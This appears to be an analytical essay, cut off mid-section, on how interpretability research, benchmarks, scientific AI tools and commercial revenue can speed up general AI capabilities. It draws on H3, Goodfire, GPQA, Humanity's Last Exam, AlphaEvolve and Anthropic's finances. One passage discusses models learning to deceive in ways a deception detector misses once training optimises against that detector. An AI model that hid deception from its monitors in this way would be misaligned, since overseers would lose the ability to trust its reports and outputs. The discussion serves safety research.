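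Large models now use Mamba layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model with 550 billion parameters that combines them with attention. NVIDIA reports that its accuracy is similar to that of three other large open models and that it runs 1.6 to 5.9 times as fast. H3 has therefore indirectly influenced at least one major model.

The link is weaker for *Kimi K3* (2026), an open model that came close to the frontier in July 2026, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It uses Kimi Delta Attention, which *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes as a finer-grained version of an earlier design, Gated DeltaNet. Different parts of its memory can fade at different rates. Kimi Delta Attention is a form of linear attention, which also inspired H3, so any influence from H3 itself is remote.

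According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), recent frontier models that use linear attention combine it either with a few ordinary attention layers or with attention limited to recent tokens. The H3 hybrids took the first approach, but so did the Gated State Spaces hybrid. The developers of the strongest closed models don't publish their architectures, so outsiders can't tell whether H3 influenced them.

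A commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study*, a LessWrong post about H3, knew of no interpretability-inspired advance that had contributed to state-of-the-art models or lasted as models grew. Nemotron 3 Ultra is some evidence that one has lasted. Still, many groups were already looking for substitutes for attention that need less compute, and Mamba's most important idea wasn't in H3. The study of induction heads probably sped up this research somewhat, but there is no good evidence that the effect was large.

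There are other cases besides H3. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog post, credits the study of attention with numerous fundamental improvements. One example is attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning, often because they come first in the text. Much of this work was informal analysis by people trying to improve models, so it is stronger evidence that understanding a model helps improve it than that safety research was responsible.

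### The debate over publishing

H3 partly prompted Hobbhahn and Chan's post. They thought publication lets more people build on a finding, helps newcomers enter the field and makes researchers more careful. But nobody can take back a published idea, and most people at a machine learning conference care more about capabilities than alignment. Hobbhahn and Chan also expected a few findings to have most of the impact, so a researcher who has published five harmless papers shouldn't conclude that the sixth will be harmless.

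They gave no general answer, but recommended sharing risky findings with a few trusted people first and publishing low-risk ones widely. They saw little risk in a paper that finds one more circuit of a familiar kind, and more in a basic insight into how networks work.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an insight can help alignment without helping capabilities about as much. Lucius, one contributor to the post, thought this unlikely, guessing that alignment requires understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training it, and that anyone who could do this would also find large improvements. If so, the small number of capability gains so far isn't reassuring, because it mostly means interpretability doesn't work well yet.

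Nate Soares, another contributor, wanted a large interpretability community that shares results internally, keeps them from outsiders and promises not to use them to advance capabilities. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, thought secrecy would hold back a field that alignment badly needs. He thought a researcher whose result is too harmful to publish should usually have picked a different project. He also thought beginners worried far too much about this, since a first project without a mentor is unlikely to affect anything.

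People have drawn opposite conclusions about publishing from the small size of the interpretability field. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued that publishing helps interpretability most, because few people work on it and many already work on capabilities. A critic in the H3 discussion replied, in effect, that the larger group will make more use of any finding that serves both purposes. Another commenter there argued that if there are many ways to improve capabilities, one more adds little, while a single workable approach to a hard alignment problem could matter a lot. That seems right for ordinary findings, but it is less reassuring about a rare insight that makes every model much cheaper to train.

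Secrecy also does more harm if interpretability depends on good software, which improves when thousands of people use it and report problems. One commenter quoted the blogger 1a3orn, who would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily.

### Using interpretability to steer training

In 2023, Nanda expected that using interpretability to improve RLHF would easily raise both capabilities and alignment, but he thought it was important to practise anyway. By 2026, the company Goodfire was doing something similar with probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's activations to predict a property of its output, such as whether a statement is made up.

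Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (February 2026) uses a probe's prediction as the reward in reinforcement learning. Goodfire reports that this reduced hallucinations without unwanted effects on other behaviour. If this result holds, the method may have only a small effect on general capability, although a chatbot that makes up fewer facts is also easier to sell. After training, using the probe while spending more computation on an answer improves results further.

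Goodfire also wants to control what a model learns from each piece of training data. Training adjusts the model's parameters according to a gradient, g, which indicates how to reduce its errors. If a direction v of length 1 corresponds to some unwanted concept, a developer can remove that part of the update:

g′ = g − (g · v)v

For example, if g = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the new update is (0, 4). Goodfire warns that this simple version eventually fails if the data require the concept, because the model will learn another way to express it. A better version could keep a model from learning to flatter users. It could presumably also help a developer train a more capable model on the same data.

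*Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a LessWrong post, raises a different objection, that optimising a model against an interpretability technique eventually degrades the technique. If a developer penalises a model whenever a detector finds signs of deception, the model may become honest, or it may learn to deceive in ways the detector misses. A commenter replied that choosing between parts of a gradient is structurally different from penalising bad thoughts, but wasn't sure this solves the problem.

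The reply applies less well to probe rewards, because the model is rewarded directly for satisfying the probe. Goodfire found that its probe still worked as a monitor, which is encouraging, but the finding concerns hallucinations, not deliberate deception. If the critics are right, a developer could end up with a more useful model and a worse way of checking it, which would lower the safety-capabilities balance even if general capability stayed the same.

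### How a test becomes a training target

A hard test can help developers even if they don't understand how their model works internally. It shows them where the model fails and lets them compare training methods. If a computer can grade the answers, developers can also use similar questions to provide rewards for reinforcement learning.

Nemotron 3 Ultra's developers ran an experiment that shows this happening. They used questions from the training portions of many public datasets, but not the test portions, as seeds for synthetic questions. Then they trained a model on 100 billion tokens with and without this data, which they call "benchmark-oriented".

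| Test | Without the data | With the data |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.8% | 66.6% |
| Programming (average) | 73.2% | 75.1% |
| Common sense (average) | 72.9% | 74.5% |
| Mathematics (average) | 87.6% | 87.9% |

The gain on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was about six times the gain on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A higher GPQA score can therefore greatly overstate how much a model has improved in general. The smaller gains may be real improvements in general capability, but they may also come from practice on similar questions, since the synthetic questions covered those subjects too.

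NVIDIA also used two research datasets on everyday norms to make training questions about moral scenarios. It lists both moral scenarios and factual recall as capabilities that the data should improve. A developer can evidently train for a test of moral knowledge in much the same way as for a test of facts.

### GPQA

GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to a summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the subject got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could search the web.

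This gap makes GPQA useful for research on scalable oversight. Researchers can ask a non-expert to supervise a model that may know more than the non-expert does, then use the experts' answers to check whether the supervision worked. Ren and colleagues report that GPQA's creators hoped such experiments would help people get truthful information from AI systems that surpass human abilities.

The same features make GPQA a good capability test. Its questions are hard, its answers are fairly reliable and a computer can mark them. When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions, where guessing gives 25%. Diamond then became a standard test for frontier models, which fits GPQA's high correlation with general capability in 2024.

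### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI, made Humanity's Last Exam with the data company Scale AI. The exam was a capability test from the start, so it isn't an example of safetywashing, but the nonprofit's involvement raises the question of capability externalities. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who coined the term "capabilities externalities", helped make the exam, as did Ren.

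*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) explains that leading models already scored over 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, which made further progress hard to measure. The team collected 2,500 questions from specialists in dozens of subjects, emphasizing difficult mathematics. The best score on these questions in early 2025 was 8%. *ReThinker* (2026) reports about 25.4% for the later model Grok-4, and in November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%.

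These figures aren't fully comparable. Fable 5.2 could use tools, and *ReThinker* describes a version of the exam with 2,158 text-only questions. The starting point was also low partly because Phan and colleagues tried each question on leading models and rejected any that the models answered correctly. A new model that was no more capable but made different mistakes would therefore have scored higher than the models used for filtering.

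Some of the questions also have errors. *HLE-Verified* (2026) warns that it is unclear how much of the difference between scores reflects capability and how much reflects flawed questions. These errors matter most when comparing models with similar scores, and they can't plausibly explain a rise from 8% to 74.2%.

### What would show that a test caused a gain

Models became much better at reasoning during those two years, in large part because of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Scores on the exam would have risen a great deal even if no developer had looked at it while training a model, so the rise is very weak evidence about the exam's own effect.

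The best evidence would be an experiment like NVIDIA's. A developer would train the same model with and without data modelled on the exam, then compare the two versions on unrelated tasks. If scores on those tasks improved too, that would be a capability externality, whereas improvement on the exam alone would mean the developer had only learned to pass it. Internal records could also help, for instance if they showed that a company kept a training method because it raised the exam score and that the method later proved useful elsewhere.

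Outsiders have to rely on weaker evidence. They could estimate each model's capability from other benchmarks, as Ho and colleagues do, and use that estimate to predict the model's exam score. If new models kept scoring higher than predicted, developers would probably be targeting the exam or something very similar. But this wouldn't show that the exam had made models more capable in general, or what the same researchers would have achieved with another target.

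### The case for hard tests, and ways to limit their reuse

Phan and colleagues argue that precise measurement is essential for research, governance and the public. If every leading model scores over 90% on the available tests, a government can't use them to tell how fast AI is improving or when it might need stronger rules. AI companies can write difficult tests for their own use, so without public ones, they might know how capable their models are while everyone else has to guess.

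There is a good case for measuring capability, but a high score on academic questions is only an indirect warning of danger. Tests of hazardous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, are more useful for deciding whether a model needs extra safeguards. They also give most developers less reason to aim for a high score.

The exam does measure calibration, which is related to safety. In early 2025, every model that Phan and colleagues tested had an RMS calibration error above 70%, so the models were usually confident and usually wrong. But calibration error can improve through capability alone. A model that is always 90% confident has an error of 82 percentage points if it is right 8% of the time, but only 16 points if it is right 74% of the time.

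Phan and colleagues keep a private set of questions to detect overfitting. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally difficult private ones, it has probably memorised answers or learned quirks of the public set. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend keeping some tests of deception private too, because developers may otherwise train models to pass them without removing kinds of deception that nobody thought to test for.

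Keeping test questions private makes scores more trustworthy but does less to prevent capability externalities. NVIDIA's model gained 11 points on GPQA without training on reserved test questions, because a developer only needs to know roughly what a test is like to make similar practice material. Keeping the whole test secret and giving the results only to regulators would make the test much harder to train for, but outside experts couldn't look for flawed questions, as they did when Phan and colleagues invited public corrections to their exam.

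## Scientific and cyber-defence applications

Using AI for science or computer security improves general AI only if something from that work, such as a faster training program, new data or an idea, reaches the people or machines that build general models. How likely this is depends on whether the work uses a general model, trains one further or builds a specialised one.

Suppose a chemist asks a chatbot to plan an experiment. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model will be no better at law or programming the next day. Its developer benefits only if the result is useful for building AI, if the developer later trains on records of the work, or if the work brings in income.

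A developer could instead train the chatbot on thousands of chemistry problems. This changes the model's parameters, which may make it better or worse at tasks unrelated to chemistry.

Another option is to build a separate model that does only chemistry. It shares no parameters with any chatbot, so nothing it learns can pass to one automatically. Its designers might still discover a method that works for other models.

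### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known specialised model. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, often about as accurately as an experiment.

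AlphaFold 2 starts by looking up related proteins from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, the amino acids there probably touch in the folded protein. The network keeps a table of relations between all pairs of amino acids and refines it repeatedly. One new component, the triangle update, revises the relation between amino acids A and B using the relation each has to a third, C, because the three distances must form a triangle. The last part of the network turns the table into coordinates.

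Text has no such geometry, and the published designs of large language models don't include triangle updates. It is easier to find examples of AlphaFold borrowing from other AI research. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) mention in *AlphaEvolve* that AlphaFold uses the transformer, which Google researchers had invented for translation. AlphaFold 3 (2024) builds structures by diffusion, a method already popular for generating images.

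AlphaFold 2 may have contributed more to later AI work through its researchers than through its designs. Bernardino Romera-Paredes, who co-authored the AlphaFold 2 paper, later led work on FunSearch, in which a language model writes programs that search for new mathematical objects. FunSearch was the direct predecessor of AlphaEvolve, which has made Google's AI training faster. But FunSearch doesn't use AlphaFold's methods, and an experienced researcher could have learned the same skills on another project.

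AlphaFold 2 also needed little computing power. DeepMind trained it on 128 cores of Google's AI chips for about 11 days. That is less than 10²² operations, or under a thirtieth of what OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3. The technical spillover from AlphaFold to general models therefore looks very small, though this isn't certain because the leading companies no longer publish their designs.

### How AlphaEvolve works

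AlphaEvolve is close to the opposite case. It uses general models, and some of its results are used directly in the systems that train those models' successors.

A person gives AlphaEvolve a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that scores any version. AlphaEvolve then picks some earlier versions from a database and includes them, with their scores, in a prompt for one of Google's Gemini models to propose edits. It runs and scores the edited program, then keeps the good versions for use in later rounds. The 2025 system used a fast model for many proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ones.

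None of this changes Gemini's parameters. A bad suggestion does little harm because it gets a low score when the program runs. But the method works only on problems where a computer can score the suggestions, which excludes much of experimental science.

### What AlphaEvolve changed at Google

Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to four engineering problems. Two involve kernels, low-level programs that carry out one operation on a chip, and one involves the TPU, Google's AI chip.

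| Target | What AlphaEvolve changed | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Rule for assigning jobs to machines | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources |
| Gemini training | Rule for splitting up matrix multiplications | Kernel 23% faster, training time 1% shorter |
| TPU circuit | Unnecessary bits removed | None reported |
| Attention on graphics chips | Code produced by a compiler | Kernel 32% faster, surrounding steps 15% faster |

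The data-centre rule fits on one line. If a job would take up a fraction c of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction m of its free memory, then

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. A machine where both fractions are 0.5 scores −3, while one where they are 0.8 and 0.2 scores −5.25. The rule thus avoids filling up a machine's processors while leaving its memory idle, or the reverse. The 0.7% applies to all of Google's computing, including search and email. Since the rule deals with ordinary processors and memory, and AI training relies mostly on specialised chips, much of the saving may not have helped AI at all.

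The Gemini result is the clearest example of feedback. Training consists largely of multiplying big matrices, and a chip has to split each multiplication into blocks that fit into its fast memory. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the block sizes. This made a matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster and shortened training by 1%, so the kernel must have taken up about 4% or 5% of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could save.

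Automatic design tools independently found the TPU simplification at a later stage, so its counterfactual effect was close to zero. The attention kernel belongs to a model Google was already running for users, so a faster kernel mainly makes that model cheaper to run. It could also help training indirectly, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of responses.

AlphaEvolve is also known for finding a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method for this case, which dates from 1969. The Gemini kernel did not use this discovery, although it sounds like a result that should speed up AI. AlphaEvolve changed only how the kernel divides up the work, not the arithmetic it performs.

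### What 1% of a training run is worth

A 1% saving shortens a 100-day training run by a day. It cuts the cost of a $500 million run by $5 million. The developer can instead keep the original schedule and do about 1% more training.

One can compare this with the usual pace of progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a 1% reduction takes

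ln(1/0.99) / ln(6) ≈ 0.0056 years

or about two days. Google's engineers would also have kept improving the kernel themselves, so the counterfactual gain is probably smaller. It would take 69 savings of this size, one after another, to halve the cost of training.

The time engineers save may matter more. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from several months to days, though Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the original time as weeks. Either way, engineers can now optimise kernels that nobody would have had time for.

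Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate in 2025 and wrote that each round of feedback took months. They also suggested strengthening the feedback by training the next Gemini models to match what current ones achieve inside AlphaEvolve. Google would then be training a general model on the results, so the effect might extend beyond more efficient computing.

### Wider use since 2025

Google DeepMind's May 2026 update, *AlphaEvolve*, describes the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs. Google put one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs into the next generation of chips, and Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, called the design counterintuitive but efficient. The update doesn't report the resulting savings in training, so it is hard to tell whether the feedback has become much stronger.

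Other companies get similar gains. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that Meta's own system for writing kernels sped up production workloads by 1.5 to 2 times and cut development time from weeks to hours. These gains are much larger than 1%, but they apply to single models or operations. As the Gemini case shows, a large gain in one kernel can be a small gain for a whole training run.

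The Gemini kernel project made Gemini cheaper to train, but much of AlphaEvolve's other work has no obvious benefit for general AI. AlphaEvolve improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It also improved a model for electricity-grid problems, increasing the share it could find workable solutions for from 14% to over 88%.

### Training on mathematics

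Training a general model on one subject raises the question of whether the model also improves at others. Problems in mathematics, science and programming are attractive for this training because a computer can often check the answers. If the model improved only in the subject it was trained on, a developer could make it better at proofs or chemistry with little effect on its general capability.

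Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this by training two copies of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, only on mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, and the other to imitate a larger model's solutions.

| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
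|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Health-care exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
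| Recognising false content (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

After reinforcement learning, the model did better on every test, including programming. Imitation helped with mathematics and science but made the model much worse at most other things.

Some of the changes probably reflect answer format more than ability. Both methods raised the planning score from about 11 to over 65, which suggests that the original model often failed to give its answer in the expected form. Reinforcement learning raised the average of the other three reasoning tests from 36.6 to 46.2. The imitating model scored only 2.3 on recognising false content, probably because it had stopped answering properly. Instruction-following hardly improved.

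Huan and colleagues also looked at more than 20 existing reasoning models and found that most models' gains in mathematics did not carry over to other areas. Gains carried over more consistently in models trained by reinforcement learning.

### Is it the mathematics?

The gains could come from mathematics in particular or from reinforcement learning on almost anything. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the two explanations using Qwen3-4B, a smaller model. They trained one copy on 5,000 mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers, and another on 5,000 ordinary chat requests, using RLHF.

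| Test | Before | Trained on mathematics | Trained on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Harder competition problems (AIME) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics raised the programming score by 24.4 points, although the problems included almost no programming. Training on chat raised the mathematics and programming scores nearly as much, so the transfer was mostly not specific to mathematics.

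A third copy trained on questions with checkable answers from many subjects, mostly science and engineering. It gained 25.7 points on the programming test and lost 4.5 on GPQA Diamond. That loss is only nine questions and could easily be chance. Still, it is odd that training on science questions improved the model's programming score but not its science score.

One explanation is that the original model already had much of the ability and the training made it easier to use. Most of the gain in mathematics and programming appeared with only 1,000 training prompts, which seems too few to teach a model to program. But the trained models also solved more AIME problems when given up to 32 attempts at each, so they weren't merely giving their best existing answer more often.

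RLHF lowered several of InstructGPT's benchmark scores, but a modern version of the method can evidently raise mathematics and programming scores a lot.

### Results that point the other way

In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), 100 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics raised accuracy on mathematics by 1.74 percentage points and lowered it in other domains by 0.31 points. The gap grew with more training. The loss outside mathematics is small, but Huan and colleagues found broad improvement.

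The direction of transfer seems to matter too. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers models trained on mathematics, programming, database queries or general reasoning, and calculates a minimum accuracy for each in the other three areas. The minimum was higher than the original model's accuracy in nine of the 12 combinations. Mathematics was the most useful subject to train on, but training on the other subjects left results in mathematics about the same or made them worse. These figures are guaranteed minimums, so they don't show exactly how well the models would do.

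The best evidence for programming comes from a much larger model, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7 Code. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained it on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts. A solution earned partial credit for each requirement it met, but no credit if it broke a feature that already worked. Scores rose on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 points. The 20-point gain came from a benchmark with only 20 tasks, of which the model solved one before training and five afterwards.

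All six benchmarks test computer work, mostly programming, so they don't show whether the model improved at anything unrelated. What it learned may still be fairly general. Before training, the typical failed attempt on one benchmark passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. The trained model forgot fewer requirements and checked its work more carefully, which are useful habits in many jobs. Mehta and colleagues also cite their earlier experiment, in which training on office work, without any software tasks, raised a programming score from 20.5% to 26.3%. They work for Surge AI, which produced the training tasks, so they have an interest in finding such tasks valuable.

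The experiments suggest that training a general model on checkable problems in mathematics or programming is likely to improve other kinds of reasoning somewhat. Results outside reasoning are too mixed to support a general rule. Huan and colleagues and Yin and colleagues used small models, mainly from the Qwen3 family, and a frontier model that has already had a lot of reinforcement learning might gain much less.

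### Proofs that software won't crash

In software defence, people have mostly used general models unmodified. One of the largest projects is a set of proofs about open-source software that Anthropic produced with Theorem, a formal-methods company.

Formal verification means proving that a program has some property, with the proof written in a language a computer can check. A proof can cover every possible input, while testing a program on a million inputs might miss the one that makes it crash. The work used to be so slow that few projects attempted it. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

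Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that the compiled test programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, for any input under 64 MB. The proofs for the 239 entry points total 180 million lines, or about 750,000 lines each (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

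The proofs apply to a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a relatively simple chip design. They don't cover every way of using the libraries, or the same code compiled for another chip. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for x86, which is harder to model but much more widely used. That project combined existing frontier AI models with expert guidance and a reusable framework.

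### New ability or existing ability?

Writing these proofs did not in itself make Claude more capable, but the project depended on general ability that was quite new.

When Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, first came out, a researcher at the formal-methods company Galois found it surprisingly good at proofs, though it needed an expert as a sort of project manager (Galois, *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*). In January 2026, *Running Claude Opus 4.5 on the Verina Benchmark* (tonyzhangnd, 2026) concluded that language models still weren't great at writing proofs about programs without extra help. Specialised provers had done best in the benchmark's original evaluation.

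Eight months later, Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that this took 11 days of largely autonomous work and 13 million lines. Part of the difference from January may be that an agent can keep trying until a proof passes, but the models must also have improved a lot.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a general-purpose model that turned out to be strikingly good at computer security, which led Anthropic to launch a project to secure critical software. Anthropic wrote that a later model, Claude Opus 5, had no specific training for cyber tasks and that its skill probably came from general improvements.

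In these cases, better defence was a side effect of general capability, the reverse of a capability externality. Attackers benefit from the same improvements, since a model that can find and fix a bug can often exploit it too. A finished proof that a library can't crash on any input favours defenders more, because it helps the people who run the library and gives attackers nothing to use.

The size of such a project's externality therefore depends on its timing. In 2024, a funder who wanted proofs for 123 libraries would first have had to pay for much better models. By October 2026 those models existed, so most of the extra money could go into the proofs.

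### Proofs as training signals

Claude's proofs could still improve AI capabilities if developers used them for training. A proof checker provides an unusually good reward because it is harder to exploit than a grading model. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a model makes things up in a proof, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and the model can try again.

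A related method has produced small gains, all on other mathematics tasks. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes training a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, with a program checking each one. Reinforcement learning on this task raised accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, from 83% to 88%, while imitation alone left it at about 82%. On harder competition problems, accuracy rose from 13% to 65%, but imitation alone had already raised it to 55%, so much of that gain probably came from learning the right answer format.

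A proof checker can guarantee only that a program meets its specification, the formal statement of what the program should do. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that writing good specifications is now the bottleneck. Suppose a developer asks a model to write a sorting program and prove that the output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification. If the model can choose its own specification during training, it can earn rewards by proving trivial claims.

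The OSS-Fuzz proofs mostly avoid this problem because the goal, that the program exits without crashing, is the same for every library. Each of the 239 entry points could therefore serve as a ready-made training task. A developer could create thousands more from other open-source code, so publishing this set adds little to what a well-funded laboratory could make for itself. Showing that such proofs are now feasible probably helps other developers more than the 180 million lines do.

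If laboratories train on such tasks, the transfer experiments suggest that the models will improve at programming and mathematics, and perhaps somewhat at other reasoning. Training models to imitate the finished proofs seems less promising, given the poor results of imitation in Huan and colleagues' experiments, although mixing a few proofs into a large general dataset would be a much milder intervention.

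### The case for narrow systems

People who want AI's scientific benefits without faster progress in general capability have good reason to prefer narrow models like AlphaFold. A protein model can't write code, run a company or persuade anyone, however accurate it becomes. Funding one is like funding diagnostics in Bostrom's scheme of differential technological development. A narrow model is also easier to evaluate, because there are fewer things it might do.

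A narrow model can still be dangerous. One that designs useful proteins, for example, might also help someone design a toxin. A funder would have to weigh this biological risk separately from the effect on general AI.

The main objection is that general models now do much of this work better. DeepMind built AlphaTensor to find faster ways of multiplying matrices. AlphaEvolve, which was not designed for that problem, went further, improving the best known methods for 14 matrix sizes. In formal proof, specialised provers led the Verina evaluation, but within a year a general model had dealt with Fermat's Last Theorem. A funder who insisted on narrow systems in these fields would have got worse results.

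But in both fields, a computer can check the answer and a language model can express its work as code or text, so they are close to what general models already do well. Success in them doesn't mean that a chatbot can replace a model trained on protein structures or DNA-sequencing errors. AlphaEvolve improved a specialised model that corrected DNA errors, rather than correcting them itself.

General models can also help build privacy and security tools without being trained to. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) concerns a form of encryption that lets a computer work on data without being able to read it. Speeding up this encryption requires only a good evaluation function and someone who understands the problem, not a stronger Gemini model.

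A team can often combine the two approaches by using an existing general model to design, improve or check a narrow system, then running the narrow system on its own. This provides some of the advantages of general models with little technical spillover, as long as existing models are good enough. If the team needs a stronger general model first, its project becomes one more reason to build that model.

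## Revenue, data and public support from beneficial applications

A hospital that pays for a chatbot to summarise patient records gives the developer money it can spend on training a stronger model, even though this use teaches AI researchers nothing new. Useful applications can also supply data on how people use a model, attract staff and win political support for building more capable systems.

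### From a payment to a training run

The accounts in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) make it possible to trace where the company's money comes from and where it goes. Anthropic published the statement in October 2026, as US law required before it could sell shares to the public.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of about $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, on computing for customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Its total spending on compute and infrastructure was $8.945 billion, according to the title of EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The other $6.5 billion, or 40 cents per dollar of revenue, went to research, model development, the company's own use and free users. At these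 averages, a hospital's payment of $1 million a year corresponds to about $150,000 of spending on computing for customers and $400,000 on those other uses.

Anthropic doesn't reserve separate machines for different purposes. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", meaning that the machines are interchangeable. Money from a hospital therefore buys the same chips as money from an advertising agency, and Anthropic can use those chips to answer questions or to train a model.

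More research compute should then speed up progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

A 1% increase in the compute a company uses for research speeds up its progress by about 0.45%. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute by the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If about $29 billion of that supports research, the hospital's $400,000 adds 0.0014% to Anthropic's research compute. The company would then complete a year's progress about three minutes sooner.

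The exponents are assumptions, so the result is only a rough guide. It suggests that one purchase has very little effect on a developer's progress, though a whole sector's purchases could have a noticeable effect. If customers in medicine and science paid for a tenth of Anthropic's research compute, losing them all would slow its progress by about 4.6%, or 17 days a year.

### Where the chain can break

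The developer may already have enough money. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. That would cover more than three years of compute at the current rate, though that rate has been quadrupling each year. Revenue from one more hospital will probably not affect whether a training run planned for next month goes ahead.

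Most of this money came from investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the filing, reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. But investors buy shares because they expect revenue, so customers can also affect the company's funding through investors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposes selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. That would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, more than nine months of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

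Customers also usually pay after a developer has decided to buy compute. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Kahn notes that the company owes much of this money however little its customers use, while many customers can cut back or leave at short notice. A hospital that cancels its contract therefore slightly reduces the number of chips Anthropic can afford to order next time, but doesn't affect existing orders. The company told investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments, so customers affect its compute purchases more over several years than over one.

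In the short run, a new customer can slow research, because a chip running a model for a hospital can't train another model at the same time. Anthropic can rent more chips at short notice, but they cost more. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic spent $5 billion on such compute in the third quarter. Revenue rose by 47% to $17 billion, but revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on short-term compute.

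### How much of the revenue is additional

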